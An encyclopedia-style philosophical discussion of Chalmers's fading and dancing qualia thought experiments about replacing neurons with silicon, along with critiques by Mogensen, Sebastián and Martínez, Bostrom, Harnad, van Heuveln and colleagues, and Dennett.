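Surgeons could replace the neurons in any order. Suppose they first replace all and only the neurons that encode visual information. A biological theorist might expect the patient to lose his visual experience but still hear the crowd and feel his headache. This patient would definitely be conscious, and he would describe the bright uniforms without seeing anything. The argument against fading qualia would apply to him, since he would be badly wrong about his own experience.

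To avoid this result, Mogensen needs to assume that the activity that encodes sounds produces experience only as part of a larger pattern of brain activity that combines information from many areas. He calls this assumption neural holism. In the patient with visual chips, the larger pattern is the same as before. If it is still brain activity, he has all of Dave's experience, including the colours. If it is not, he has no experience. If it is indeterminate whether it is brain activity, then it is equally indeterminate whether he hears the crowd and whether he sees the uniforms. So he never definitely hears without having visual experience.

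According to Mogensen, this does not imply that people with damage to the visual cortex cannot hear. Their remaining neurons belong to a larger pattern that contains no visual information, and because that pattern is different, it can be a different experience. In the patient with chips, by contrast, visual information still contributes to the whole.

Holism implies that if the patient's overall pattern still definitely counts as brain activity after the operation, he definitely sees red and yellow, even though silicon now encodes all the visual information. On this view, what the chips contribute to his experience depends on how much neural tissue remains elsewhere. Biological theorists who think that the look of red depends on the chemistry of visual neurons cannot accept this.

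Mogensen bases neural holism on phenomenal holism, the view that the sounds, colours and pains you are experiencing now are conscious only because they belong to one total experience. One argument for this view is that it explains why all of a person's experiences at a given moment belong together. Global workspace theory also supports it. Neither reason favours neurons over silicon. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who defends a version of the theory, sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture would not be conscious.

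According to Victor Lamme's theory of vision, activity confined to areas at the back of the brain can produce visual experience without any brain-wide pattern. If so, holism is false. But people might be unable to report experiences produced this way, so even healthy people might have experiences that they cannot accurately judge. Block draws this conclusion, which would weaken the noticing principle.

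Mogensen therefore sees a dilemma for Chalmers. If Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism, as he does with some reservations, biological theorists can use it to escape his argument. If he rejects it because of theories like Lamme's, he loses some of his support for the noticing principle. Mogensen grants that Chalmers may have a way out, since the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a local theory of vision. Not every biological theorist can use Mogensen's defence, either. Block, arguably the most prominent of them, favours a theory much like Lamme's.

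### A sentence in fainter and fainter pencil

Epistemicists reject truth-value gaps. They think that every vague word has a sharp boundary, although we cannot find out where it is, so there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald. They would have to say that replacing one particular neuron turns brain activity into something else, and so ends Dave's vivid experience. The account with many definitions has a similar result. In the example above, "Some system has Dave's experience and the next one does not" is true on all 40 definitions, so it is true, even though no statement that identifies the pair is true.

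Mogensen therefore offers a second defence, in which vivid experience vanishes at one step. He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over down a page, pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing (which philosophers call the vehicle) gets fainter, but its meaning (the content) stays the same. Every sentence describes socks of the same bright yellow, until there is no sentence and so no description.

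Experiences have content too. Dave's experience represents a yellow triangle on a player's jersey, though the experience is neither yellow nor triangular. Mogensen suggests that the replacement degrades the experience as a vehicle while its content stays the same, until there is no vehicle left. When we try to attend to our experience of a blue sky, we usually end up attending to the blue of the sky. If we rarely or never notice anything about an experience except its content, Joe would be unlikely to notice a change in the vehicle.

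The pencil case shows how a gradual change can have an all-or-nothing result without any strange law of nature. Nothing special happens to the paper when the last faint sentence becomes marks that are not a sentence. Someone who thinks that experience simply is brain activity can say the same about the last neuron, but a dualist can't, because the laws connecting brains with experience would have to include the jump. Chalmers's objection to discontinuities in nature is therefore stronger against dualists than against the biological theorists Mogensen defends.

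The comparison is less convincing as a description of Joe's experience. We can see that handwriting is faint because it has a look as well as a meaning. It is harder to say what has got worse about an experience that seems exactly as vivid as before to the person who has it. A biological theorist could answer that the brain contains less neural tissue, but this change in material does not explain what it means for the experience itself to be degraded.

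According to Mogensen, Chalmers's case of a surgeon who makes experience blink on and off by swapping one neuron is less strange than it sounds. Some scientists have found evidence that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would not expect to notice the gaps, because we have no experience during them. The same would be true of gaps that a surgeon produced. However, this does not explain why a single neuron should matter so much, and it does not apply to cases in which someone stays conscious while their experience changes.

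### A tipping point

In *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*, Sebastián and Martínez (2024) defend sudden loss without relying on vagueness. They criticise philosophers for assuming that an abrupt change must have an abrupt cause. Many systems spend most of their time near a stable state, and a tiny change in conditions can remove that state, so that the system moves to a different one. Mathematicians call this a bifurcation.

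Their example uses an equation for H, the vividness of a person's experience:

dH/dt = LH + H<sup>3</sup> − H<sup>5</sup>

The left side is the rate at which H changes over time. L corresponds to the number of active neurons, but it must be on a shifted scale because the important values are negative. H stays constant when the rate is zero, which is always the case at H = 0. For any other H, dividing by H gives L + H<sup>2</sup> − H<sup>4</sup> = 0, so H<sup>2</sup> = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2. When L is between −0.25 and 0, the plus sign gives a stable value, to which H returns after a small disturbance, while the minus sign gives an unstable value, from which any disturbance drives H away.

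| L | Stable value above zero | Unstable value above zero |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1875 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| −0.25 | the two values meet at 0.71 | the two values meet at 0.71 |
| below −0.25 | none | none |

As L falls to −0.25, the stable value of H decreases to about 0.71. If L falls any further, H can settle only at zero. Sebastián and Martínez conclude that experience suddenly disappears.

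Mogensen answers with Chalmers's point about intermediate values. H falls continuously from 0.71 towards zero, and only the set of stable values changes discontinuously. Stability is arguably not a magnitude, so the example is consistent with Chalmers's claim that magnitudes in nature depend continuously on one another. The defender also cannot say that a person is conscious only while H is stable, since a person with any value above zero has some experience. Mogensen also objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation.

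He adds that nothing in the example determines whether the fall is fast or slow. In fact, the equation implies that the smaller the change that triggers the fall, the more slowly it starts. If L drops below −0.25 by a small amount ε, H stays near 0.71 for roughly π/√ε units of time, which is about 31 units if ε is 0.01 and about 314 if ε is 0.0001. A unit could be a millisecond or an hour. Either way, the subject's experience weakens during the fall while he judges that nothing has changed, so he is then just like Joe. He was already somewhat like Joe before the fall, since his vividness had sunk to 0.71.

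The equation also implies that two brains with the same number of neurons and the same organisation could differ in whether they are conscious. At L = −0.1875, vividness is stable at both 0.87 and zero. A brain that starts above 0.50 will settle at 0.87, and one that starts below 0.50 will settle at zero. Sebastián and Martínez would need to find some other physical difference between the two brains, or accept that their histories alone determine which one is conscious.

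In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) use a bifurcation to explain the brain activity that accompanies conscious access. But a sudden change in neural activity changes how the brain functions, and the replacement series rules out any such change. Schwitzgebel makes a related point about phase transitions. When water freezes, many of its properties change together, so that you can suddenly rest a coin on it. If consciousness could vanish while memory, attention and action stayed the same, it would hardly affect what people do.

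### Less experience of the same kind

Bostrom (2006) suggests in *Quantity of experience* that Joe might have less experience than Dave without his experience being duller. He first argues that if two brains are in exactly the same state of pain, there are two pains, not one, because otherwise copying a brain in agony would do no harm as long as the original was still suffering.

He then argues that the quantity of experience need not be a whole number. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, and imagines building it from unreliable parts. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only when both inputs are 1, but in this computer it gives the right output only 99% of the time. The computer will usually go wrong, but on one lucky run every part happens to work correctly.

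If the parts are almost perfectly reliable and produce the correct sequence, the computer clearly runs the program. If their outputs are completely random, a correct sequence is a coincidence and the computer does not run the program. In between, it would be arbitrary to pick an exact degree of reliability at which the experience appears. The experience cannot appear piece by piece either, because every part of the computer is equally unreliable. Bostrom concludes that the quantity of experience varies while its character stays the same, so such a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. He also considers calling it indeterminate whether the computer runs the program, and suggests that fractions of a mind could describe such cases more precisely.

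If Joe's experience declines in this way, he has less of the experience of red, in the same sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people have identical headaches. The red does not turn to pink. Bostrom says that Joe would then not be failing to notice a change in the quality of his experience, because there would be none. Bostrom concludes that this argument for invariance is weaker than it seemed, but not that invariance is false.

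Mogensen replies that Bostrom has to say what happens at the end of the series. If every loss of quantity, including the last, preserves the character of the experience, then Robot is conscious. If the last replacement removes the experience, then vivid experience disappears suddenly, which Chalmers ruled out for reasons Bostrom did not dispute. Bostrom could answer that the last step removes only a tiny quantity of vivid experience, so the change is small. This would resemble Mogensen's own claim that the last faint sentence can disappear without its content having faded.

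A more serious problem is that Bostrom's fractional quantities of experience come from unreliable parts, and reliability is a feature of how a system functions. Chalmers's chips are exactly as reliable as the neurons they replace. An objection to Chalmers based on fractional experience therefore needs a separate reason to think that changing the material alone would reduce the quantity of experience.

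## Switching between a neural and a silicon circuit

If the gradual argument works, Robot experiences something, but the red uniforms might not look red to Robot. They might look blue, or like nothing Dave has ever seen. Chalmers adds another thought experiment to rule out inverted qualia, in which a switch transfers part of a person's mental processing from neurons to silicon and back.

### Why the gradual series is not enough

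Suppose Dave sees red, his silicon isomorph sees blue, and the systems between them see intermediate colours. None of them has to be badly wrong about their experience, as Joe was when he claimed to see vivid colours and fine distinctions that he lacked. A system halfway to blue can have colours as vivid as Dave's and can experience every difference between shades that it reports. What it calls "red" differs from what Dave calls "red", but anyone who believes in inverted qualia already accepts that.

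In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious what the halfway systems would see. Perhaps no colour we know would fit all their judgements about which colours are alike. He suggests that they might see colours new to us that form a continuous path from red to blue, which he finds odd but not wildly implausible.

According to van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, two different experiences can fit the same thoughts equally well, so it doesn't help to say only that experience and thought must fit together. They add that someone who can't say what a colour is like on its own should still be able to tell when one colour has changed into another. Chalmers therefore wants a case in which one subject has both experiences.

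Two well-known thought experiments about inverted colours don't conflict with organisational invariance. In one, someone rewires the connections between your eyes and the central areas of your brain while you sleep, and you wake to a red sky and yellow grass. A person with this wiring from birth would have learned to call the sky blue, so the inversion might never show in his behaviour. But his wiring gives him a different functional organisation, so he isn't your isomorph. The other is Block's Inverted Earth, where the sky is yellow and the grass is red. Kidnappers take you there and fit you with lenses that invert colours, so everything looks normal to you. Your surroundings have changed, but your internal organisation and your experience stay the same, as Chalmers's principle predicts.

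### Finding two neighbours who differ

The argument starts by assuming that Dave sees red where his silicon isomorph sees blue. Chalmers picks out the systems in the series that are 10% silicon, 20%, and so on up to 90%. With Dave and the isomorph at the ends, there are eleven systems and ten steps between them. He claims that at least one step must produce a significant difference in experience, one that a person would notice if he had both experiences.

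Suppose, for illustration, that the experiences of red and blue lie 30 units apart, where one unit is the smallest difference in colour experience that a person can notice. If there were ten steps and each were smaller than 3 units, the series would never reach blue. So at least one step must be 3 units or more, which is well above the smallest difference a person can notice. In general, if the two ends lie a distance D apart and there are n steps, at least one step must be D/n or more.

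The colours needn't change evenly. They could all change at one step, or go from red to blue through green. A detour makes the path longer, so the largest step must still be at least 3.

If the two ends lie only 9 apart, however, each step might be 0.9, and all of them could go unnoticed. Then no pair of neighbours is suitable for the argument.

This reasoning assumes that distances between experiences behave like distances on a map, where no route between two points is shorter than the direct one. It also assumes that we can compare the experiences of different systems on one scale. An opponent who believes in inverted qualia can hardly object in principle to comparing experiences across systems, since she does so when she says that the isomorph sees blue where Dave sees red. But she could still doubt that the difference between the two colours has a size. The fixed threshold of 1 is a simplification,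 and the argument requires only that people can notice differences well above their threshold.

Chalmers argues that some changes in experience are too small to notice. Red paint could be turned blue through a thousand changes of shade, each too small to notice. If none of them altered the experience, the blue paint would look the same as the red. Since red and blue obviously look different, some of the changes must have altered the experience. Chalmers therefore applies the noticing principle only to significant changes.

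### The backup circuit

Chalmers takes one of the two neighbours to be himself, here replaced by Dave, and calls the other Bill. They differ physically only in one small region, where Bill has silicon chips and Dave has neurons. In this example, Bill sees blue where Dave sees red.

1. Dave looks at an apple on his desk and sees red.
2. Surgeons install a silicon circuit like Bill's in Dave's head as a backup. They fit it with transducers and effectors, but its outputs don't yet reach the rest of his brain. Dave still sees red, because the new circuit plays no part in his mental processing. For all the difference it makes, Chalmers says, he "might as well have eaten it".
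3. Someone flips a switch. It pushes the neural circuit's output connections aside and attaches the silicon circuit's effectors in their place. Dave is now just like Bill, except for a disconnected neural circuit that affects nothing. Since Bill sees blue, Dave now sees blue.
4. Someone flips the switch back and forth, and the apple alternates between red and blue before Dave's eyes.

These alternating experiences are the dancing qualia.

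In the main version, both circuits always receive the same inputs, so their states continue to match and the switch only has to change which one sends outputs. Chalmers says one could also disconnect the idle circuit's inputs. Its states would then become outdated, so someone would have to update them before each flip.

The isolated version is more complicated, but it answers a possible doubt about step 3. Someone who thinks that neurons themselves matter to experience might suspect that the idle neural circuit still produces an experience of red, since it continues to receive signals from the eyes and respond as usual. Isolating the circuit cuts off those signals. Chalmers also suggests destroying the neural circuit when the switch flips, which would remove the doubt completely but allow only one flip.

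### Why Dave cannot notice

Dave's functional organisation after the flip is the same as it would have been without it. He therefore keeps looking at the apple and, if asked, says that its colour hasn't changed. He doesn't jump, exclaim or even briefly lose concentration. Any such reaction would mean that the two circuits affect the rest of the brain differently, but they are isomorphic by definition.

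Dave doesn't silently think "My qualia just flipped" either. As in his reply to Searle, Chalmers argues that the switch can't give Dave new beliefs, because it changes only the material of one circuit.

So Dave's experience changes from red to blue while he is rational and paying full attention, and he can't tell. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's situation. Joe's experience is steadily faint, while Dave's changes suddenly and repeatedly. Dave also makes a different kind of mistake from Joe. He may be right each time he says "This is what red things look like to me now," but he wrongly thinks the apple looks the same as it did a moment ago.

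Dave can make that mistake only if he is the same subject before and after the flip, and van Heuveln and colleagues think Chalmers has not shown that he is.

### Whether our own qualia are dancing

Chalmers adds that if dancing qualia are possible, they might be happening to us all the time. The molecules in our neurons constantly change their positions and make-up. We should expect evolution to have kept the functioning of our neurons fairly stable, since behaviour depends on it. But natural selection would not prevent changes that leave functioning the same, because they don't affect survival. If experience depends on such details, the colours we see might be changing constantly.

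We don't believe that our own qualia are dancing without our noticing, and Chalmers thinks our reason is the noticing principle. Someone who accepts dancing qualia in the switch case has given up that principle, so she can no longer use it to rule them out in her own case. Chalmers compares the idea that qualia dance to the idea that the world began five minutes ago. Neither involves a contradiction, but we don't take either seriously.

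Chalmers's opponents have to take constant dancing seriously if they think that experience depends on the exact arrangement of molecules, but not if they think that it depends on having living neurons, because neurons remain neurons when their molecules move around. Chalmers replies that there is no principled reason why a change from neurons to silicon should matter when changes within neurons do not. A biological theorist can answer that her theory gives a reason, just as a chemist can explain why replacing the molecules in a glass of water with alcohol changes what is in the glass, while replacing them with other water molecules does not. But her confidence that her colour experiences are stable then depends on her theory, and she can't support it by saying that she has never noticed them change.

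Chalmers says that we could in principle carry out the experiment, but that there would be no point, since he already knows he would report a constant red. He expects the experience would convince him even more firmly that organisation determines qualia. But his opponents predict the same report, so it would give them no reason to change their minds.

### Small inversions and the size of the swap

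Chalmers admits that the argument doesn't cover every case. For example, it doesn't rule out very small differences in experience. Between a dark red and a slightly darker red there might be nine other shades, so close together that nobody could distinguish neighbours. If Dave's experience differed from his isomorph's by only that much, each of the ten switches could produce a change too small to notice, and it would be normal for Dave to miss it.

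Swapping a larger share of the brain means fewer and bigger steps, so it catches smaller inversions.

| Share of the brain swapped | Number of steps | Total difference that could escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| one-tenth | 10 | less than 10 |
| one-fifth | 5 | less than 5 |
| one-quarter | 4 | less than 4 |
| one-half | 2 | less than 2 |

But the share can't be too large. Chalmers says that if the switch replaced half of the brain, someone might reasonably suggest that it had created a new person. That person wouldn't be expected to notice a change, since he had never had the earlier experience. Chalmers guesses that the switch could replace 20% or 25% of the brain without raising this problem, though he gives no argument for the figure. Surgeons could also replace a smaller share at each step. With red and blue 30 apart, they could divide the series into twenty steps of 5% each, and at least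 one step would still change the experience by 1.5 or more. A smaller share makes it easier to believe that Dave survives the flip, but it also means the argument fails to rule out some larger inversions.

Chalmers thinks the structure of the brain may solve the problem. If colour experience depends mostly on a small part of the visual cortex, surgeons could swap that part alone and produce the whole inversion in one step. The argument would then apply to any inversion large enough to notice.

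Chalmers lets the unaltered human brain be one of the two neighbours, but the derivation guarantees only that some pair of neighbours differs noticeably. That pair might be the 40% and 50% silicon systems, and someone who trusts the noticing principle only for ordinary brains could refuse to apply it to them. It would also help here if surgeons could change the experienced colour by replacing one small area, because they could start with an ordinary brain and the subject would still have normal neurons everywhere else after the flip.

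If experience isn't localised in this way, very mild inversions remain possible. Chalmers regards them as harmless because they would be too slight to be interesting. He also thinks it would be arbitrary for the world to allow small inversions but no large ones. An opponent could reply that we should expect this if experience depended mostly on organisation and slightly on material. The wood of a violin affects its tone, but no choice of wood makes it sound like a trumpet. Even a slight effect of material would make organisational invariance strictly false, but the principle would still be close to the truth. A silicon isomorph of Dave would still see something very like red.

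### Attention, speed and history

The noticing principle applies only to experiences the subject is paying attention to. People miss large changes in pictures when they are attending to something else. So the argument doesn't rule out a change in the colours at the edge of Dave's visual field when the switch flips. Chalmers thinks an opponent who relied on this possibility would have to accept a very unattractive theory, in which organisation determines the experiences we attend to while material affects the others. If the switch turned a red patch at the edge of Dave's vision green, the patch would presumably turn red again whenever he attended to it.

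If an isomorph runs a thousand times faster than Dave, one of its circuits won't work properly in his brain. But we could slow the isomorph down to Dave's speed before doing the experiment. The argument would then show that the slowed isomorph has the same experiences as Dave. The original isomorph's experiences could differ from Dave's only if slowing it down had changed them, and Chalmers sees no reason why speed should invert colours if nothing else can.

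The switch also can't test whether experience depends directly on the past, because it operates on one person with one past. Chalmers imagines that someone born in the Southern Hemisphere might see green where a physically identical twin born in the North sees red. A person's past affects his experience by changing his brain, but the twins have identical brains, so a distant event would have to affect one twin's present experience without leaving any trace in his body or surroundings. Chalmers finds this implausible. He also says the gradual argument doesn't have this gap, because its systems can have different pasts.

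In a note, Chalmers reports that Bogen and Lycan suggested that a system with the right organisation purely by accident would have no qualia, because qualia require teleology (roughly, having purposes). He objects that this would make experience depend on a system's history. He thinks it better to accept that the accidental system would have qualia, though he notes that such an accident is very unlikely.

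### Rewiring both ends

*The Conscious Mind* also answers an objection meant to make dancing qualia seem reasonable. In the objection's example, a switch rewires the inputs to the central areas of Dave's brain, so that blue things produce the signals that red things used to produce and vice versa. It also rewires the outputs from those areas to compensate, so that the rest of the brain works exactly as it would have without the rewiring. When Dave looks at the apple, his experience would almost certainly change from red to blue, yet he would behave as if nothing had happened. The objection is that if this can happen, the same could happen in the original case.

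Chalmers first points out that rewiring the outputs would be hard. Exchanging two sorts of colour input is simple, but the outputs include retrieved memories and instructions for movement, which aren't marked as belonging to red or to blue. To find the right replacement output, one would probably have to simulate everything the central areas would have done with the original input. The simulation would then control Dave's behaviour, and his central areas would have no effect on it.

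The more important reply is that this switch preserves behaviour without preserving organisation. The central areas go into different states, and those states could support new thoughts. Chalmers imagines that he would notice the change and try to respond, and would feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his actions. This is much like Searle's story of the patient who is horrified to hear himself say things he doesn't mean, except that the rewired brain has processes that could support the horror, which Searle's patient lacked. The case therefore doesn't support the idea that experience could change without any change in organisation.

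### Using the switch against absent qualia

Chalmers also uses the switch to argue against absent qualia. If Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, he argues, two neighbouring systems in the series differ significantly in how vivid their experience is. With the backup circuit installed, flipping the switch back and forth would then make Dave's experience alternate between vivid and tepid without his noticing.

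This version assumes that experience weakens gradually. If it vanished all at once, one of the two neighbouring systems would be a fully conscious person and the other would have no experience. Flipping the switch would then make Dave unconscious for a moment, leaving no conscious subject to notice the change. An opponent who believes in sudden loss therefore doesn't have to accept that anyone is conscious but wrong about their experience. Chalmers still needs his separate objection to sudden loss to answer her. The switch argument would work against her only if replacing one region removed Dave's visual experience but left him conscious in other ways, and Mogensen's holism is designed to avoid that result.

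Mogensen points out that his first reply to the gradual argument doesn't involve fading experience either. In the earlier example, the acceptable definitions of "brain activity" set the maximum share of silicon at values from 30% to 69%. Switching from the 30% system to the 40% system would take the subject from definitely having Dave's experience to having it under 30 of the 40 definitions. It would then be indeterminate whether he had the vivid experience, but he would never definitely have a tepid one.

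### Harnad's objection

In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that Chalmers's method makes the result inevitable. He compares feeling, his word for conscious experience, with motion. A computer can simulate the solar system in as much detail as we like, but no planets move inside it. A simulated heart doesn't pump blood. Nobody thinks otherwise, because we can see that nothing is moving or pumping. Feeling is as real as motion, but only the one who feels can observe it.

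A switch between real planets and a computer that simulates them would preserve the pattern of cause and effect, at least in the sense that matters to Chalmers's argument, but anyone watching could see that the planets move and the computer doesn't. Harnad thinks a switch between a brain and a computational copy might make just as great a difference to feeling. Observers wouldn't see the difference, and the subject couldn't tell them about it, because Chalmers stipulates that the system behaves the same way throughout. In Harnad's view, the argument establishes only what Chalmers already assumed.

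Harnad thinks feeling might depend, as heating does, on some physical property that a computation lacks. He thinks something other than a brain could have that property, so he does not claim that neurons are necessary. He also does not claim that an unfeeling copy of a person is possible, only that Chalmers can't rule it out by assuming that the two would behave alike.

Chalmers could answer the comparison with motion by saying that his argument concerns what the subject can observe. The supposed absurdity is that Dave himself can't tell that his colours have changed, not that people watching him can't. No similar principle applies to the planets, since we don't expect a solar system to notice whether it is moving.

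Harnad can reply that noticing doesn't have to be a matter of functioning. It feels like something to notice, he says, so perhaps Dave does notice the change but can't express it. He quotes Chalmers's remark that such noticing would be "a thin event indeed", since it could have no effect on anything else in the system, and objects that the difference in feeling could still be enormous. But this would put Dave in the position of Searle's trapped patient. He would notice the change without being able to mention it, act on it, or keep it in any memory that affected his later thoughts. In Harnad's most striking example, the switch alternates between a feeling state and one with no feeling at all, which he compares to day and night. This avoids the difficulty, because nobody is present at night to make a mistake, but only by giving up the noticing principle.

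Harnad's charge of circularity is partly right. Chalmers stipulates that Dave's functioning doesn't change, but he needs the noticing principle to conclude that Dave's experience doesn't change either. If noticing is a matter of functioning, the principle implies that whenever an attentive person's experience changes significantly, his functioning changes too. That is close to what Chalmers wants to prove. The switch lets him move from a claim about one person at two times, which most people find obvious, to a claim about two systems made of different materials, which most people don't find obvious. The argument is therefore not circular, but almost all of its force comes from the noticing principle.

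### Which argument is stronger

In 1995 and 1996, Chalmers thought that the switch made an even better case against absent qualia than gradual replacement did. He wrote that an opponent might accept Joe, but that dancing qualia are "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". Even then, he acknowledged that the switch leaves a few more loopholes.

Mogensen reports that Chalmers later reversed the order, ranking the gradual argument above the switch in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010), but does not say what changed his mind. It may have been the extra loopholes, or that the switch requires more assumptions about the subject. Dave has to remain the same person after the flip and compare his present experience with an earlier one. In the gradual argument, Joe only has to describe what he is experiencing now, and he is wrong even if he remembers nothing.

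The change matters most for inverted qualia, because the gradual argument doesn't apply to them. If the later ranking is right, Chalmers has a better case that a silicon isomorph would be conscious than that red things would look red to it.

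## Whether one subject can compare the two experiences

Dave can notice that the apple has turned from red to blue only if he compares how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers hasn't shown that anyone can make this comparison. They accept his starting points, including the dualist view that experiences are not physical states but depend on physical states by law. They also agree that it would be very implausible for a person's colour experiences to switch back and forth without his noticing. They deny only that this would happen if organisational invariance were false.

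### CarboBob and SiliBob

In their example, a man called Bob has a natural visual cortex and a silicon duplicate of it. A switch determines which of the two works with the rest of his brain. For the reductio, we assume that when Bob looks at an apple, he sees red with the natural cortex and blue with the silicon one.

Chalmers describes the flip as something that happens to one person, writing, for example, that his experience will change "before my eyes". Van Heuveln and colleagues object that this assumes only one person is involved. In another text, Chalmers has the colours dance before the system's "inner eye". They think this phrase suggests a false picture, in which the visual cortex produces colours and a little observer in the rest of the brain looks at them. The rest of the brain can't see anything by itself, because seeing is done by the whole system, including whichever cortex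 is in use.

They therefore give each whole system a name. CarboBob consists of Bob's body, his natural visual cortex and the rest of his brain. SiliBob shares the body and the rest of the brain but has the silicon cortex. When Bob speaks, the position of the switch determines which system we are hearing from. Their Crucial Question is whether the system now in use experiences any change when someone flips the switch.

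Chalmers's argument requires that one subject can compare the two experiences, but some critics think he gives no reason to believe this. They accuse him of equivocating between a change of experience and an experience of change. He shows that there is a change of experience, because CarboBob sees red and then SiliBob sees blue, but he doesn't show that any system is aware of one colour giving way to the other. Similarly, when a bald president succeeds a grey-haired one, the president's hair changes, but nobody loses any hair.

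One could say that two people take turns in Bob's head, each with his own experiences that come and go. Van Heuveln and colleagues mention this view only to show that Chalmers hasn't ruled it out. They think it is equally reasonable to define an individual by physical make-up or by functional organisation, so any argument about how many individuals are present will be circular. The Crucial Question is supposed to avoid this issue.

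Van Heuveln and colleagues don't define their terms quite as neutrally as they think. Suppose we call a car with its old tyres OldCar, and the same car with new tyres NewCar. NewCar never went through a change of tyres, because by definition it has always had the new ones, but the car in the driveway did. Similarly, SiliBob has the silicon cortex by definition, so he can't have gone from seeing red to seeing blue, but it doesn't follow that nobody did. Van Heuveln and colleagues need more than their definitions to show that one subject can't compare the two experiences, and they offer three arguments.

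### Remembering with a different cortex

The first argument is about memory. Van Heuveln and colleagues assume that a system can experience a change of colour only if it recollects the earlier colour. If the brain stored the look of past experiences, SiliBob could retrieve CarboBob's red and compare it with his own blue. But on the dualist view that Chalmers accepts, the brain can store only physical states, and experiences are not physical.

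They propose instead that the brain rebuilds a past experience by reusing some of the mechanisms that were active the first time, and say that psychological evidence supports this. On this view, the remembered colour depends on which cortex is in use now. SiliBob remembers looking at an apple, because his memory works exactly as CarboBob's does, but he remembers it as blue, so it seems to him that the apple has always been that colour.

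A decorator might make the same mistake. She records the colour of a wall as a recipe, and a year later she mixes a sample from the recipe to compare with a fresh tin of the same paint. If the supplier has changed the pigments in the meantime, the sample and the fresh paint will match each other but not the wall.

Harnad suggested that perhaps only the subject could detect the flip. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about memory, the subject can't detect it either.

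The argument depends on where in the brain the memory of the apple is rebuilt. Suppose natural tissue rebuilds the apple as red and silicon tissue rebuilds it as blue. If the rebuilding happens inside the swapped part, the remembered colour changes with every flip. If it happens outside, Bob always remembers red. The tissue there is made only of neurons, and it is in the same state whichever cortex is in use because both cortices send it the same signals.

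| Where colour memory lies | Switch moves to | Apple looked | Apple now looks | Bob remembers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside the swapped part | silicon | red | blue | blue |
| inside the swapped part | neurons | blue | red | red |
| outside the swapped part | silicon | red | blue | red |
| outside the swapped part | neurons | blue | red | red |

When Bob's colour memory is inside the part being swapped, it is wrong after every swap but always agrees with what he sees. He has no evidence of a change, so it is hard to say that he ought to notice one.

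In the third row, by contrast, Bob sees blue, remembers red, and judges that the two are the same. He has both experiences at once, so he ought to be able to tell them apart. The mismatch would last as long as the silicon cortex was in use, which would be a lifetime for someone born with one. This is as strange as anything in Chalmers's own story, and it doesn't require anyone to flip the switch. In the fourth row Bob again has a false memory that agrees with what he sees, so he ought to notice a change in one direction only.

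Van Heuveln and colleagues place colour memory inside the swapped part. They reason that the mechanisms responsible for colour experience must be there, since otherwise the two Bobs would not see different colours. But they claim only that remembering colours uses some of the same mechanisms as seeing them, so other mechanisms used in remembering could lie elsewhere. Chalmers could choose to swap only the tissue for seeing colours if surgeons could separate it from the tissue for remembering them, but not if the same tissue is used for both.

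The memory argument also doesn't help someone who thinks that silicon weakens experience instead of changing its colour. SiliBob would see a pale pink apple and remember a pale pink one, so he would find no change. But, like Joe, he would say that the apple looks bright red, which would be false of his present experience whatever he remembered. The argument therefore leaves Chalmers's case against absent qualia mostly intact.

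### Dennett's two operations

Ten years earlier, Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, had argued that people can't tell a change in their experience from a change in their memory of it. He imagines a patient who wakes to find that the grass looks red and the sky yellow. A surgeon could have brought this about in either of two ways:

- by inverting the signals early in the visual system, for example in the optic nerve, so that the patient's colour experiences are the opposite of what they were;
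- by leaving those signals alone and inverting the links through which the patient compares today's colours with those he saw before.

After the second operation, the grass looks the way it always did, but not the way the patient remembers it. He is just as amazed as he would be after the first, and he cannot tell from his experience which operation he had.

Dennett thinks an inversion within one person is no easier to verify than a difference between two people, although philosophers had hoped it would be. He imagines a machine that feeds your visual experience into my brain through a cable. I report that your sky is yellow. A technician turns the plug around, and I report that it is blue. We can't tell which way round the plug should go, except by adjusting it until our reports agree. He thinks memory is like this cable, because it links a person's earlier experiences to later ones and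 might distort them on the way.

Dennett also describes a man named Chase, for whom surgery makes sugar taste salty. Chase gradually adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and passes every test he could pass before. Sugar may now taste to him as it did before the surgery, or it may still taste salty and his memory of its old taste may have changed to match. Chase can't tell which, and Dennett thinks a complete physiological theory wouldn't settle it either. In the second case, Chase is in the same position as Bob in the first row of the table.

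None of these cases is a counterexample to organisational invariance, because all the operations alter how the brain works. The cases do count against the noticing principle, since they suggest that a person's opinion about whether his experience has changed is only as reliable as his memory.

But a believer in inverted qualia takes a risk in relying on Dennett, who concludes that there are no qualia in the private and ineffable sense he gives the word. If there is no fact about whether Chase's taste or his memory has changed, there may be no fact about whether Bob sees red or blue either. An opponent of invariance needs there to be a fact about what Bob sees, so she can accept Dennett's point about memory only if she rejects his conclusion.

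### Replacing everything at once

In their second argument, van Heuveln and colleagues change the switch so that it replaces Bob's whole brain. Each flip instantly creates a copy of the current brain in the other material and destroys the original, so there is never more than one brain, and no part of the old one remains to act as the little observer. SiliBob's brain could just as well have come into existence if CarboBob had never lived, so they conclude that CarboBob's experiences make no difference to SiliBob's. Readers who still have doubts can imagine replacing the entire body, in which case the new SiliBob would not exclaim that he had just become conscious.

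They think the original case is the same in the respects that matter. The idle cortex affects nothing, and its state has to match the working cortex's at the moment of the flip, so it might as well be a newly made copy.

This argument proves less than it seems to. If someone created an exact duplicate of you just after you saw a traffic light turn green, the duplicate would also seem to remember a red light. Its experience would not depend on your having existed. Yet you noticed a real change. What matters is whether the change leaves a trace, and the third argument addresses this directly:

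1. Experiences depend on physical states. If SiliBob experienced a change of colour, some physical state of his would have to correspond to that experience.
2. SiliBob's physical state after the flip is the same as it would be if he had been the connected system all along.
3. If he had been the connected system all along, he would not experience a change.
4. So he does not experience a change after the flip.

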